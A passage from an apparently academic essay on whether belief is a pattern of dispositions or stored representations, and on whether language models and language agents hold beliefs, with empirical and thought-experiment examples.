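
100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

courses of conversation, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. (A language model is not a machine of this kind, since its weights are far too few to list every conversation, and it has to compute replies to texts nobody anticipated.) But a theory of what belief is should also give the right answer about things that could never exist. Schwitzgebel accepts as much when he says that, on a purely behavioral theory, even a block of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow always acted like a believer.

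His own theory doesn't exclude Block's machine, even though the machine only looks things up. The theory includes cognitive dispositions, such as the tendency to draw conclusions, but he defines these by the behavior and experience they lead to, and he says that low-level architecture doesn't matter. If the judge types two premises and asks what follows, the machine prints the right conclusion. So only a lack of conscious experience could stop it from believing, and within the limits of its list it would still have belief*, the pattern without the experience. Anyone who thinks the machine doesn't believe because it doesn't reason must add a condition about how it produces its answers. Dispositionalists have a weaker reply to this objection than to any other.

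### Findings from psychology

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that representations explain experimental results that a dispositionalist can only redescribe. For example, in a 1956 card-sorting study by Jerome Bruner and colleagues, people told to pick out the spades and clubs worked faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions cover the same cards. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the two groups had differently structured beliefs about their task. Someone in the second group who saw a spade had to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before sorting it. A dispositionalist can say that her belief includes a disposition to sort slowly, but this doesn't explain where the disposition comes from.

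Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely more heavily on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs, a task designed to be dull, then paid each person either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was fun. Those who received $1 later rated the task more highly than those who received $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas a person who had lied for $1 had to see herself as dishonest or decide that the task hadn't been so bad. In a related experiment, people rank a set of albums, choose between two that they ranked about equally, and rank them all again. The chosen album tends to rise and the rejected one to fall, even among people with amnesia who can't form new conscious memories. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs are concrete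 things in the mind that follow psychological laws, often without our awareness.

The evidence for dissonance is less secure than it looked when they wrote. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a replication in 39 laboratories, with almost 4,900 participants, of an experiment in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than people who feel they have little choice, but the replication did not find this difference. People who wrote the essay did shift their attitudes more than people who wrote about something neutral. Keith Chen and Jane Risen had already found a flaw in the album design in 2010. A first ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, so the album she takes home is probably one she preferred all along. A second ranking would tend to show this even if her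 preferences never changed.

Another of their examples fits the representational view more closely. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. The flashed 3 made them quicker to respond to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3, so a mere association between the numbers can't explain the effect. Some process in these people had apparently applied the rule in the right direction.

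Schwitzgebel doesn't object to research of this kind, but he replies that it produces a science of how humans, or perhaps mammals, think, and that an account of belief should also cover creatures built differently. Personality psychology can describe extraversion scientifically without saying what produces it in the brain. He concedes that representations may well explain the findings, but he rejects the argument's underlying principle that whatever best explains the generalizations about belief must be what belief is. The card-sorting result gives little support to that principle, since a dispositionalist can agree that people keep the wording of their instructions in mind while they work.

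### Whether most beliefs have a stereotype

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, return to Chisholm's point with a different example. Most people who believed a cup contained hemlock would refuse to drink from it, but Socrates drank. Schwitzgebel would treat Socrates as an exception to the stereotype for that belief, but Moore and Botterill think most beliefs have no stereotype.

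Moore and Botterill argue that philosophers choose examples like rain and umbrellas, where nearly everyone has the same desires. The belief that it is 6:30 in the morning makes one person jump out of bed to catch a train and another pull up the duvet, and it has different effects again at an airport or on a battlefield. The belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena has hardly any connection with what most people want, so its stereotype includes only a tendency to say so when asked, in people who wish to be informative. Even the belief that there is beer in the fridge would make someone who regarded alcohol as a contamination leave the house. On their view, a belief is a piece of information, and it inclines us to nothing until it combines with other states of mind. Defining it by its effects is therefore like defining the distance between two towns by how long the trip takes with each means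 of transport.

Schwitzgebel answers part of this objection. A woman who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous might put some on to get rid of a suitor. He counts her disposition to do so as part of having the belief, and we can infer that she has this disposition even though no one has listed it. So the stereotype has to consist largely of conditionals that mention desires. Moore and Botterill object that any such list would be endless, but this is harmless if a rule generates the list. Stalnaker's definition, which ties a believer's actions to her desires, is such a rule. It covers Socrates, the early riser and even a tourist looking for Napoleon's house.

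A drawback of the rule is that it makes beliefs look much less like personality traits. A greedy person shows his greed in fairly definite ways, whereas the belief about the time can show itself in almost any way. A dispositionalist could respond by giving up separate stereotypes and describing the whole person at once. Owens (2014) defends a view that suits this approach, on which having certain beliefs, desires and character traits is just having certain behavioral, cognitive and phenomenal dispositions. Moore and Botterill's argument is a good reason to change how Schwitzgebel states his theory, but it doesn't show that belief is something other than a pattern of dispositions.

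They also deny that in-between cases favor dispositionalism. Konstantin's surname may remain in memory while becoming harder to retrieve. Antonio may have two contradictory beliefs about God, one guiding him in church and the other in debates. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum similarly hold that people store beliefs in separate fragments, and that Geraldine believes both that her son smokes marijuana and that he doesn't, even while she is busy with a client's account. They add that dissonance explains why she is so hard on a friend whose daughter uses drugs. That explanation is rather loose, since she could also have eased the conflict by deciding that a little marijuana does no harm.

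These accounts show that representationalists can describe in-between believing. They also distinguish losing a name from losing access to it, which suggests looking for a prompt that brings the name back. But Moore and Botterill add that having a representation doesn't settle what a person really believes, and that sometimes there is no clear answer. If a representation that affects someone once in a lifetime isn't enough for belief, then belief depends partly on how widely the representation guides what she says and does, which is very close to what Schwitzgebel was describing.

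### The alien and the plaid dungarees

Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine an alien whose insides, unlike those of Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, are known. They are as different from ours as they could possibly be. While snooping on our internet, the alien sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees. It recoils in horror and exclaims something in its own language, using its usual noun for such clothes and an adjective it uses for things it finds ugly. It would never buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Its feelings and inferences match those of a human who hates plaid dungarees. Schwitzgebel expects most of us to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

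He then reverses the example with a creature whose internal architecture is as similar to ours as possible, but which has no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees, feel any distaste for them, or agree with a friend who calls them ugly. Nothing is suppressing these reactions, and the creature isn't preparing for a part in a play. It seems wrong to say that it believes the dungarees are hideous, whatever its architecture.

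A representationalist can reply that the alien must have representations too, in some unfamiliar format, or it couldn't recognize the dungarees or draw conclusions about them. This reply is plausible, and it defends representationalism in its broadest form. It is less helpful to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who say that laws discovered by cognitive science determine what makes a state a belief, and who include the discomfort of dissonance among those laws. On their view, an alien that calmly gave up its opinions whenever the evidence went against them would apparently have no beliefs. They might accept this result, since they warn against relying on ordinary intuitions about who believes what.

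Schwitzgebel also argues from the purpose of the word "believe." Suppose we said that your friend Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while your friend Jordan, who has a different architecture, only "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common. We care what our friends think because we want to know which birthday presents they would like and whether they are quietly judging a new boyfriend's clothes. We could use the third word to convey this, even about new acquaintances whose internal workings we didn't know. He concludes that the third word's meaning is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

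People sometimes care about architecture, such as when they have to predict how someone will react in a situation unlike any they have observed. Schwitzgebel allows for this by saying that architecture matters insofar as it supports the things we care about. He gave it a larger role in the 2016 blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, where he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism on the day scientists found the structure that a person has if she believes her daughter is at school. This fits badly with the alien example, because a discovery about human brains would give us no reason to deny that the alien has beliefs.

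### Counting stored beliefs

Schwitzgebel's main complaint against representationalism is that it leads to questions about the number of our beliefs that nobody can answer. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), an excerpt from his 2026 paper, concerns a woman named Cynthia who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on forever. Even without the large numbers, she has beliefs about the beer's brand, price, location, container and so forth. With nine such features and ten possible values for each, there are

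10⁹ = 1,000,000,000

closely related things for her to believe. If she had a separate representation for only one percent of them, she would be storing ten million representations about some beer.

Schwitzgebel is arguing against a strict form of representationalism, on which a person who believes that P normally has a stored representation with exactly that content. Its defenders usually answer that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs, such as that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, and that the rest are tacit, meaning that she could quickly derive them. Schwitzgebel objects that this makes it too easy to have beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since its digits add up to 4, but most people who know the rule didn't believe this before they did the sum and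 were only disposed to come to believe it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments can show which beliefs a person stores, because inferring something should take longer than retrieving it, other things being equal. Someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets should therefore agree faster that there are eight than that there are fewer than 127. They admit that other things often aren't equal, since recalling an old password can take longer than working out that the universe contains more atoms than Bush presidents. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate the time Cynthia spends retrieving a belief about Lucky Lager from the time she spends understanding the question.

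Representationalists could avoid most of the counting by no longer claiming that each belief has its own sentence in the head. Moore and Botterill hold that some beliefs are more like maps or images, and a single map of the fridge could hold a lot of information about the beer. But Cynthia doesn't believe everything that someone could work out from her map, so a representationalist still has to say which of it she believes. If that depends on what she is ready to say, expect and act on, it depends on her dispositions.

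## Whether language models believe: the three main answers

Philosophers have given three main answers to whether language models believe anything. Schwitzgebel thinks a system without conscious experience can be at most an in-between believer. Narrow dispositionalists think belief doesn't require experience, and some philosophers argue on this basis that certain AI systems already have beliefs. Others think a model's outputs depend so heavily on the prompt that they never form the pattern of a belief.

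### In between at best

A language model has behavioral dispositions, such as to output certain text in reply to certain prompts. It may also have cognitive ones, such as a tendency to draw conclusions. But if it has no conscious experience, it lacks the dispositions to feel things that are part of Schwitzgebel's stereotypes. However well it answers questions about France, it would never feel surprised to read that the capital was Lyon. Geraldine, the mother who half knows that her son smokes marijuana, is in between because her dispositions conflict. A model without experience would be in between because it lacks some of the dispositions, even if its answers were always consistent.

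Schwitzgebel includes experience because when we ask what someone believes, we want to know about their experience as well as their behavior. If a friend believes she failed an exam, we care whether she is lying awake over it, not only whether she will sign up for the resit. He holds this part of his view less firmly than the rest. He has no strong objection to leaving experience out, and he suspects that insisting on it may soon look old-fashioned. He also doesn't claim that AI systems could never be conscious. He expects researchers to disagree about that for a long time, because any test for consciousness relies on assumptions that some of them reject.

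In the meantime, people will want to talk about what a model is likely to say and infer. For this purpose, Schwitzgebel proposes belief*. A system has it if it has the right behavioral dispositions, along with cognitive dispositions that we can characterize through networks of behavioral ones. According to Schwitzgebel, a language model might believe* that P if it meets five conditions, slightly reworded here:

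- When someone asks it directly about P, it would consistently output P or something to the same effect.
- When P is relevant to other text it is producing, it would frequently output P or text consistent with P.
- It would rarely output the negation of P, text that would amount to a claim of ignorance about P if a human had written it, or the negation of something that follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs*.
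- When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply Q, and the truth of Q matters to what it is about to output, it would commonly output Q or enter a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
- These dispositions are relatively stable unless new evidence against P comes up.

Words like "consistently" and "rarely" are deliberately vague, because our standards for human beliefs and personality traits are vague too. The conditions also mention the model's other beliefs*, so nobody can establish from a single answer that the model believes* something.

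The belief* that Paris is the capital of France is an easy case. Schwitzgebel tested GPT-4 on it for *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), a blog post with an earlier version of the list that left out stability. When he suggested that the capital was Nice, the model contradicted him. It also recommended other destinations for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital, so it could use the fact as well as state it. By 2025, he thought that models showed excellent stability and use of inference on such common knowledge. He noted one possible exception in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), in which Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla talked models from October 2025 and February 2026 out of equally basic facts, though some of the newer ones resisted longer.

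Models did much worse when he asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Manganese has atomic number 25, iron has 26 and cobalt has 27, so the answer is cobalt. In 2023, GPT-4 first answered iron and then switched to technetium, which is element 43. On March 11, 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered iron, giving it atomic number 27. It then listed the three elements with their correct numbers and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other occasions, it simply got the question right or wrong.

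That answer fails the first condition because the model did not consistently output "cobalt", and the third because the model first gave an answer incompatible with cobalt. It is less clear whether the model believed* that cobalt has atomic number 27. It included this fact in its list, but it had just given iron the same number. Under the fourth condition, its failure to use the fact also counts against the belief*, but only slightly, because a believer* need only draw such conclusions "commonly".

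Schwitzgebel's general verdict was that the models of 2025 did not meet the conditions. They made things up too often, lost track of what they had said, reasoned inconsistently, and could easily be coaxed into a statement and then out of it. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes said yes, sometimes said no, and sometimes wouldn't choose until he pressed it. He dated the manuscript September 4, 2025, and wrote that the situation was changing fast. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, because a single degree of belief inferred from a model's outputs helps to predict its responses to new prompts.

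Even in 2025, Schwitzgebel's verdict varied by topic. He thought a model could believe* that Paris is the capital of France but have no belief* about waffles, and he proposed no exact boundary between the two kinds of topic. Because people are inconsistent too, he thought we should not demand too much consistency from models, and that we can attribute a belief* whenever the attribution is good enough for our purpose. He also predicted that people would drop the asterisk. Once the meaning of "believe" had shifted in this way, asking whether a model "really" believes would seem like a philosopher's quibble.

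### Belief without experience

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Their argument concerns language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and populated with agents running on a version of GPT-3.5. Each agent starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. As the agent moves around the town, the program records its observations as English sentences in a file called the memory stream. The language model scores these memories for importance, selects the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The agent can revise the plan if something unexpected happens.

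One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of Smallville, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their replies into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little besides the goal of holding a party connects these conversations.

They then apply Stalnaker's definitions, on which beliefs and desires are dispositions to act in ways that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. The party planner acts in ways that would tend to bring about a party, given what it has observed about the town, so on these definitions it wants a party and has the beliefs that guide its planning. They suggest that, for such an agent, believing that P is having a sentence that expresses P in its memory stream, because this comes with the right dispositions to speak, act and reason. They add that many representationalists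 should also accept that these agents have beliefs, since the sentences have meanings and affect what the agents do.

The program gives the model only some of the agent's memories when it makes a plan. If the program never retrieved a particular sentence, that sentence would not affect anything the agent said or did, and a strict dispositionalist would deny that the agent had the corresponding belief.

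Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think Stalnaker was right to leave experience out of his definitions. If advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also object that Schwitzgebel, as far as they know, never showed that an account that includes experience explains more than one with only behavioral and cognitive dispositions. Adding cognitive dispositions already deals with various objections to pure behaviorism.

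Schwitzgebel's 2025 paper gives an argument about what we care about when we attribute beliefs, rather than about what best explains behavior. He could also say that what we would know about the aliens is that they have belief*. He admits that people's intuitions probably diverge about "zombies", imaginary beings that behave exactly like us without experiencing anything. The alien example is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already think that belief can exist without experience. Both sides could agree on everything the party planner would say and do, and disagree only about whether to call it belief.

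A drawback of the narrow view is that it makes belief very common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on Marcus's or Stalnaker's definition, even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that helped it reach its goal. Someone who finds this absurd could require more varied behavior for belief, and newer systems show it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe coding agents that divide a large task into parts, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. A natural explanation of this behavior is that the agent believes there is a bug in one of the files and wants to satisfy the user's request.

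Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, proposes a more cautious version of this answer. He distinguishes mental concepts by how much they depend on the mechanism that produces a state. Some people report having no mental images, yet they can work out whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. We say that they do this without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery, because our concept of imagery includes something about how the mind does the task. Shevlin calls such concepts deep, and includes nausea and pain among them. He thinks belief and desire are shallower, because we usually attribute them on the basis of stable behavior. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we can say she believes that eating meat is wrong without knowing anything about her brain.

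On this basis, he suggests that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. Their beliefs would differ from ours. Many that a model picks up from a user last only as long as the conversation, and models presumably feel no anguish when they give up a conviction. But human beliefs vary too. A religious conviction may be part of someone's identity, while a belief about where she left her glasses comes and goes easily. Shevlin also mentions the Capgras delusion, which the philosopher Andy Egan describes as halfway between belief and imagination.

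He concludes that we should describe belief along several dimensions instead of treating it as something a system simply has or lacks. These dimensions include how well a belief responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other beliefs in reasoning, and how much emotion it carries. A chess computer's "beliefs" would score poorly because they concern only the game and support no inferences beyond it. A language model's belief-like states cover almost anything people can put into words, and they can combine to produce new conclusions.

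Shevlin's proposal is rather close to Schwitzgebel's, since both describe a system that has much of the pattern of belief but lacks some of it. However, Shevlin sets consciousness aside, while for Schwitzgebel its absence would rule out full belief. Shevlin grants that models will probably fail the test if belief is a specifically human psychological kind, with the quirks that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe. He thinks the answer is more open if belief is something humans and machines could have in common.

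### No belief

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that it makes little sense to talk literally about a chatbot's beliefs. They compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theater. A hidden text at the start of the conversation describes a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues the text as that character would. If the user asks for the capital of France, the best way to stay in character is to answer "Paris". With a different opening, or enough coaxing from the user, the same model will play a different character with different opinions. None of these characters speaks for the model, which on their view has no true voice of its own.

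Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. Suppose it says a teapot. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may say a watering can, which fits all its earlier answers equally well. This couldn't happen if it had chosen an object at the start. They think that a model is similarly uncommitted to any one character. At each point in a conversation, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They note that a chatbot could easily avoid the problem in the game by writing down its object where the user can't see it.

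Goldstein and Levinstein use this work to make a more general argument from instability. A believer in Stalnaker's sense pursues her ends by a range of means, guided by a picture of the world that stays much the same. If slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, it is hard to identify any ends or picture of the world that would explain its behavior. They consider this potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires, although they sketch two replies.

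Tom is sure at home that the ferry runs on Mondays and sure at the office that it doesn't. He is unstable, as models are, yet he counts as in between believing and not believing. Someone who thinks that models have no beliefs at all has to explain why models don't count as in between too. The best explanation is probably that Tom has two settled patterns, each tied to a place where he spends much of his time, whereas a model can write as a geographer, a flat-earther or a compulsive liar, depending on the opening text. Nobody would say that an anthology of plays is in between believing and not believing in God just because some of its characters affirm that God exists and others deny it.

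Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt about coding agents, which might seem too purposeful for this comparison. An agent gets its goals from the user's prompt and usually starts each session with no memory of the last one. Its original training, later fine-tuning, the developer's system prompt and the user's instructions all shape its behavior, and it is unclear which takes priority. The agent may therefore have a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

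The argument from instability works well for some topics, such as waffles and eggs, but not for others, such as Paris. Shanahan and colleagues explain that regenerating a reply many times can separate stable outputs from unstable ones. A model that is making something up will give answers with very different meanings. But a model whose training ended before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022 will keep naming France, the 2018 winner, as world champion. They compare this to a person who asserts a falsehood in good faith, and say that the model is playing a character who has this belief. Given the steady answer, a dispositionalist will want to know whether the model's inferences are steady too.

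So showing that a model has no belief even about Paris depends on the claim that it is only playing a role. We don't credit an actor with her character's beliefs because she acts differently when the play is over. If the model is role-playing "all the way down", as Shanahan and colleagues put it, there is no offstage behavior to contrast with the performance. Shevlin raises a related problem. An actor's real beliefs and intentions explain why her character behaves so predictably, so without a real actor, we need another explanation of why attributing beliefs to a model predicts its behavior so well. One possibility is that it learned from human writing to combine familiar patterns of speech. Shevlin finds this plausible for base models, which have had no fine-tuning and tend to drift between voices, but less plausible for assistants that keep a consistent character while taking in new information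 and working with other agents.

Shanahan and colleagues were mainly discussing base models, and they say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects their metaphor. Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* gives a different reason for doubt, one that doesn't depend on a model changing its answers. In his example, Bob and a simple chatbot both say that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob could look at a map, ask someone who has been there, or change his mind if he turned out to be wrong, but the chatbot can only exchange text with its user. Shanahan holds that something has beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world. A bare language model, considered apart from any larger system, is even further from belief, because at a basic level it only predicts sequences of words.

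This reason applies less and less as developers connect models to search engines, cameras and robots, and Shanahan says the concept of belief then becomes more applicable. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he adds that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory could narrow the gap between role-playing needs, desires and selfhood and really having them. He explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he doesn't endorse a reductionist view of language models and is concerned with the misuse of words, not with metaphysics. His work can therefore be used to argue for the third answer, but he doesn't go as far as flatly denying that any current system has beliefs.

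### Where the answers part

One disagreement is about which dispositions count toward belief. Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have experiences, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't require them, and Shanahan looks for an ability to check what one says against the world. Even complete consistency in a model's answers wouldn't settle this disagreement.

They also disagree about what a changed answer shows. A model that calls a herbal remedy useless when asked plainly, but endorses it to a user who insists it works, might have no stable belief* about the remedy. On Stalnaker's account, it might instead have a stable belief that the remedy is useless and a desire to please the user. Shanahan and colleagues would say the second user's remark led the model to play a different character.

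Which of these descriptions is right depends partly on who has the dispositions. If both answers belong to a single believer, they conflict. If each conversation or each character has its own believer, then one believer thinks that the remedy works and another thinks that it doesn't, just as two people can disagree.

Finally, Schwitzgebel lets the amount of coherence required depend on the purpose of attributing the belief*. If most users ask about the remedy plainly, a developer who wants to know what the model will usually tell users can reasonably say that it believes* the remedy is useless. A doctor whose patients are already fond of the remedy would be unwise to say so, because the model may answer those patients differently.

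## Which dispositions count when behavior is mostly text

Ryle's skater could show that he believed the ice was thin by keeping to the edge of the pond or calling his children away from the middle. A language model produces text, and even its actions on a computer begin as text that another program carries out. So we need to ask what a model could be disposed to do, besides asserting p, that would count toward believing p.

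Suppose a model is helping Ana tidy up her computer. Early in the session it lists the contents of her folders, and the list shows a file called lease.pdf in the folder Housing. Let p be the proposition that lease.pdf is in Housing. The model might then have several kinds of disposition that bear on p:

- It answers "Housing" when Ana asks where lease.pdf is.
- It gives an equivalent answer when she rewords the question, for example by asking which folder has her rental contract or whether lease.pdf is in Taxes.
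- It draws consequences from p. If Ana mentions that she never backs up Housing, it warns her that she may have no other copy of the lease.
- It relies on p while doing something else. When she asks for a script that emails the lease to her landlord, it writes the path Housing/lease.pdf, although nobody has asked where the file is.
- It chooses or bets as if p were true. If it may search only one folder, it picks Housing.
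- It acts on p through tools. It issues a command to open Housing/lease.pdf, and if the command fails, it searches elsewhere or asks Ana whether she moved the file.

A choice can also show how confident the model is. Suppose that going to the wrong folder would waste 10 minutes, while a full search always takes 3. Someone with credence *c* in p who goes straight to Housing should expect to waste 10(1 − *c*) minutes on average, which is less than 3 when *c* is above 0.7. So if a model is trying to save time and goes straight there, it acts like someone with a credence above 0.7.

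The five conditions that Schwitzgebel proposed for a language model's belief* concern only text, but he also describes a robot that assists a nurse. The robot left a patient's pills in a drawer yesterday, and someone has secretly moved them. When the pills are due, the robot rolls to the old drawer, finds nothing, and asks whether somebody moved them. The example is based on a test that psychologists use to study how children understand false beliefs. Ana could run a similar test by moving her lease to her Taxes folder while the model is busy. If the model then tries to open Housing/lease.pdf, we can explain its mistake by saying that it still believes* the lease is there.

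### Whether text is action

Some philosophers would deny that purely textual dispositions count toward belief, however many of them a model has. Schwitzgebel points out that if belief requires dispositions to act with a body in the world we share, then robots might have beliefs but a text-only model never could.

Shanahan holds a more moderate view. He thinks the idea of belief is "bound up with behaviour", and that the word originally applied to people and other animals. A bare language model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, so he finds it misleading to speak of its beliefs. A chatbot does behave, and he is happy to say loosely that ChatGPT "thinks" someone wrote a certain paper. But a simple chatbot can't go and see whether a pot is full of water. Shanahan thinks talk of belief fits best when someone can look for herself and then change what she says and does,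 so he thinks the word needs fewer caveats as developers add cameras, tools and robotic bodies.

Ana's model can look for her lease by listing the files in a folder, much as Ana would by reading a list of files on a screen. So the objection has little force for beliefs about files, at least when the model can run commands. It has much more force for beliefs about what is in a pot, because the model can't look into one. How much contact with the world a believer needs seems to depend on what the belief is about.

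Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some language models already have robotic limbs. Google's PaLM-E, from 2023, could pick out a bag of potato chips and fetch it when a user asked. They also argue that text alone allows a wide enough range of actions. People do a great deal by writing, and Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why a human who could act only through text should lack beliefs and desires.

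This imaginary person answers only half of the objection. She can act only by writing, but we naturally picture her seeing and hearing, and Shanahan's example is about finding things out. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss contact with the world separately. A model's internal states concerning cats can be traced back to cats through the texts people wrote about them. A capable system might also form hypotheses about what produced its texts, as scientists do about things too small to see. These are good reasons to think a model can represent things it has never perceived. But a model that had only read an old description of Ana's folders couldn't discover that she had since moved the lease.

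The philosopher Grace Helton argues that someone has a belief only if they can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do revise their beliefs within a conversation, even though their weights stay fixed after training. If a new list shows that Housing is empty, the model can stop saying that the lease is there. It loses this correction when the conversation ends, though people also forget things they have learned.

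Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study in which Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT models play the ultimatum game as evidence that models can plan through text. In the game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The older of the two models tested tended to make higher offers as the proposer after playing as the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think such behavior suggests that models can use game theory. This is weak evidence, because the earlier round was part of the text the model was continuing and could have shifted its offers without any strategy.

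Coding agents are better evidence, because they often write out a plan and then follow it through many steps with real tools. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that these agents get their goals from users, but this is mainly a problem for attributing desires. An office assistant may file papers only because her boss tells her to, but she still has beliefs about where they are.

The agents' lack of lasting memory bears more directly on belief, since Ana's model would not retain information about her lease overnight unless it saved a note. A belief can last only an hour, but an hour of consistent behavior is rather weak evidence of the stability that belief* requires.

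Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods produce only shallow, prompt-dependent tendencies rather than real deliberation. This makes it harder to infer beliefs from actions. If the model doesn't open Housing when Ana asks for her lease, it may not believe the lease is there, or an instruction in its system prompt to avoid personal documents may have outweighed her request.

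### One disposition or several

The dispositions concerning the lease might all come from a single tendency to write whatever fits the text so far. Once "lease.pdf" and "Housing" appear together in the context, a model with this tendency will often pair them in its answers, scripts and commands, since all of these are text.

This matters for how much we learn from each test. Suppose that a system that believes p has a probability of 0.9 of passing any one of six tests, and that a system without the belief has a probability of 0.3. Passing one test then multiplies the odds that the system believes p by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the results are independent of each other, apart from their dependence on the belief, passing all six multiplies the odds by

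3⁶ = 729.

If a system that passes one test is certain to pass the others, passing all six multiplies the odds by only 3.

A dispositionalist may object that belief consists in dispositions, so they are not merely evidence for it. But nobody can test all of them, so we have to use the ones we observe as evidence about the rest. A common source is not a problem in itself, since Ana's answers and actions about the lease may all come from one memory of saving it. The worry is that the model's dispositions may come from a general tendency to repeat nearby words, which would have little to do with where the lease is.

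We could test this by making word associations in the text conflict with what the model has learned. For example, Ana could mention several times that she needs the lease for her taxes. A model that only follows associations between words might then look in the folder Taxes. We could also change the original list so that it shows the lease in Taxes, and check that the model's answers, inferences and commands all change accordingly. Each test should start from a fresh copy of the conversation. Otherwise the model's first answer becomes part of the context, and the model can pass later tests by copying that answer.

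These tests would show that the dispositions depend on information about the lease, but not that they are separate from one another. To show that, we would need to change one without changing the others. Suppose Ana wrongly insists that the lease is in Taxes, and the model politely agrees but still opens Housing when it needs the file. Its answer has then changed while its action has not. Since the two can differ, when they agree on other occasions we learn more from seeing both than from seeing only one.

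Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, study whether models that explain their choices are merely imitating explanations. They had models choose between two options at a time, each described by graded attributes, and compared the attribute a model said mattered most with its choices. Suppose a model says it picks apartments by rent, but over hundreds of pairs it nearly always picks the shorter commute. We would then learn little from its explanation about how it chooses. Smolin and Wilder's evidence that beliefs help predict models' outputs comes only from one-off decisions, not from long tasks with tools.

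### Looking inside the model

Instead of running all these tests, we might look for the belief inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein think this could make the question easier for representationalists, since researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models. Researchers often train a probe, a small program that learns to predict something about a text from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text). If a probe accurately predicts from the activations alone whether a sentence is true, researchers may conclude that the model represents truth.

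*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that interpretability methods can't identify beliefs unless researchers also study behavior in many contexts. A probe trained on sentences labeled true and false might be detecting whether experts accept them, because experts usually accept the true ones and reject the false ones. An early probe of this kind failed on sentences containing negations.

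Their main concern is that a probe may not distinguish belief from acceptance. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes acceptance as treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. If Ana tells the model to assume that the lease is in Housing while it drafts a plan, the model may rely on that assumption throughout without believing it. Philosophers separate the two by varying the context, because acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and otherwise stays much the same.

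Varying the stakes isn't enough to test for acceptance, however, because someone who searches only when the stakes are high may have the same belief throughout. Suppose their credence that the lease is in Housing is 0.9, and a search takes 3 minutes. If a mistake wastes 10 minutes, going straight to Housing wastes 1 minute on average, which is better than searching. If a mistake wastes 100 minutes, going straight there wastes 10 minutes on average, and searching is better. A better test would be to tell the model to drop the assumption and then ask where the lease is.

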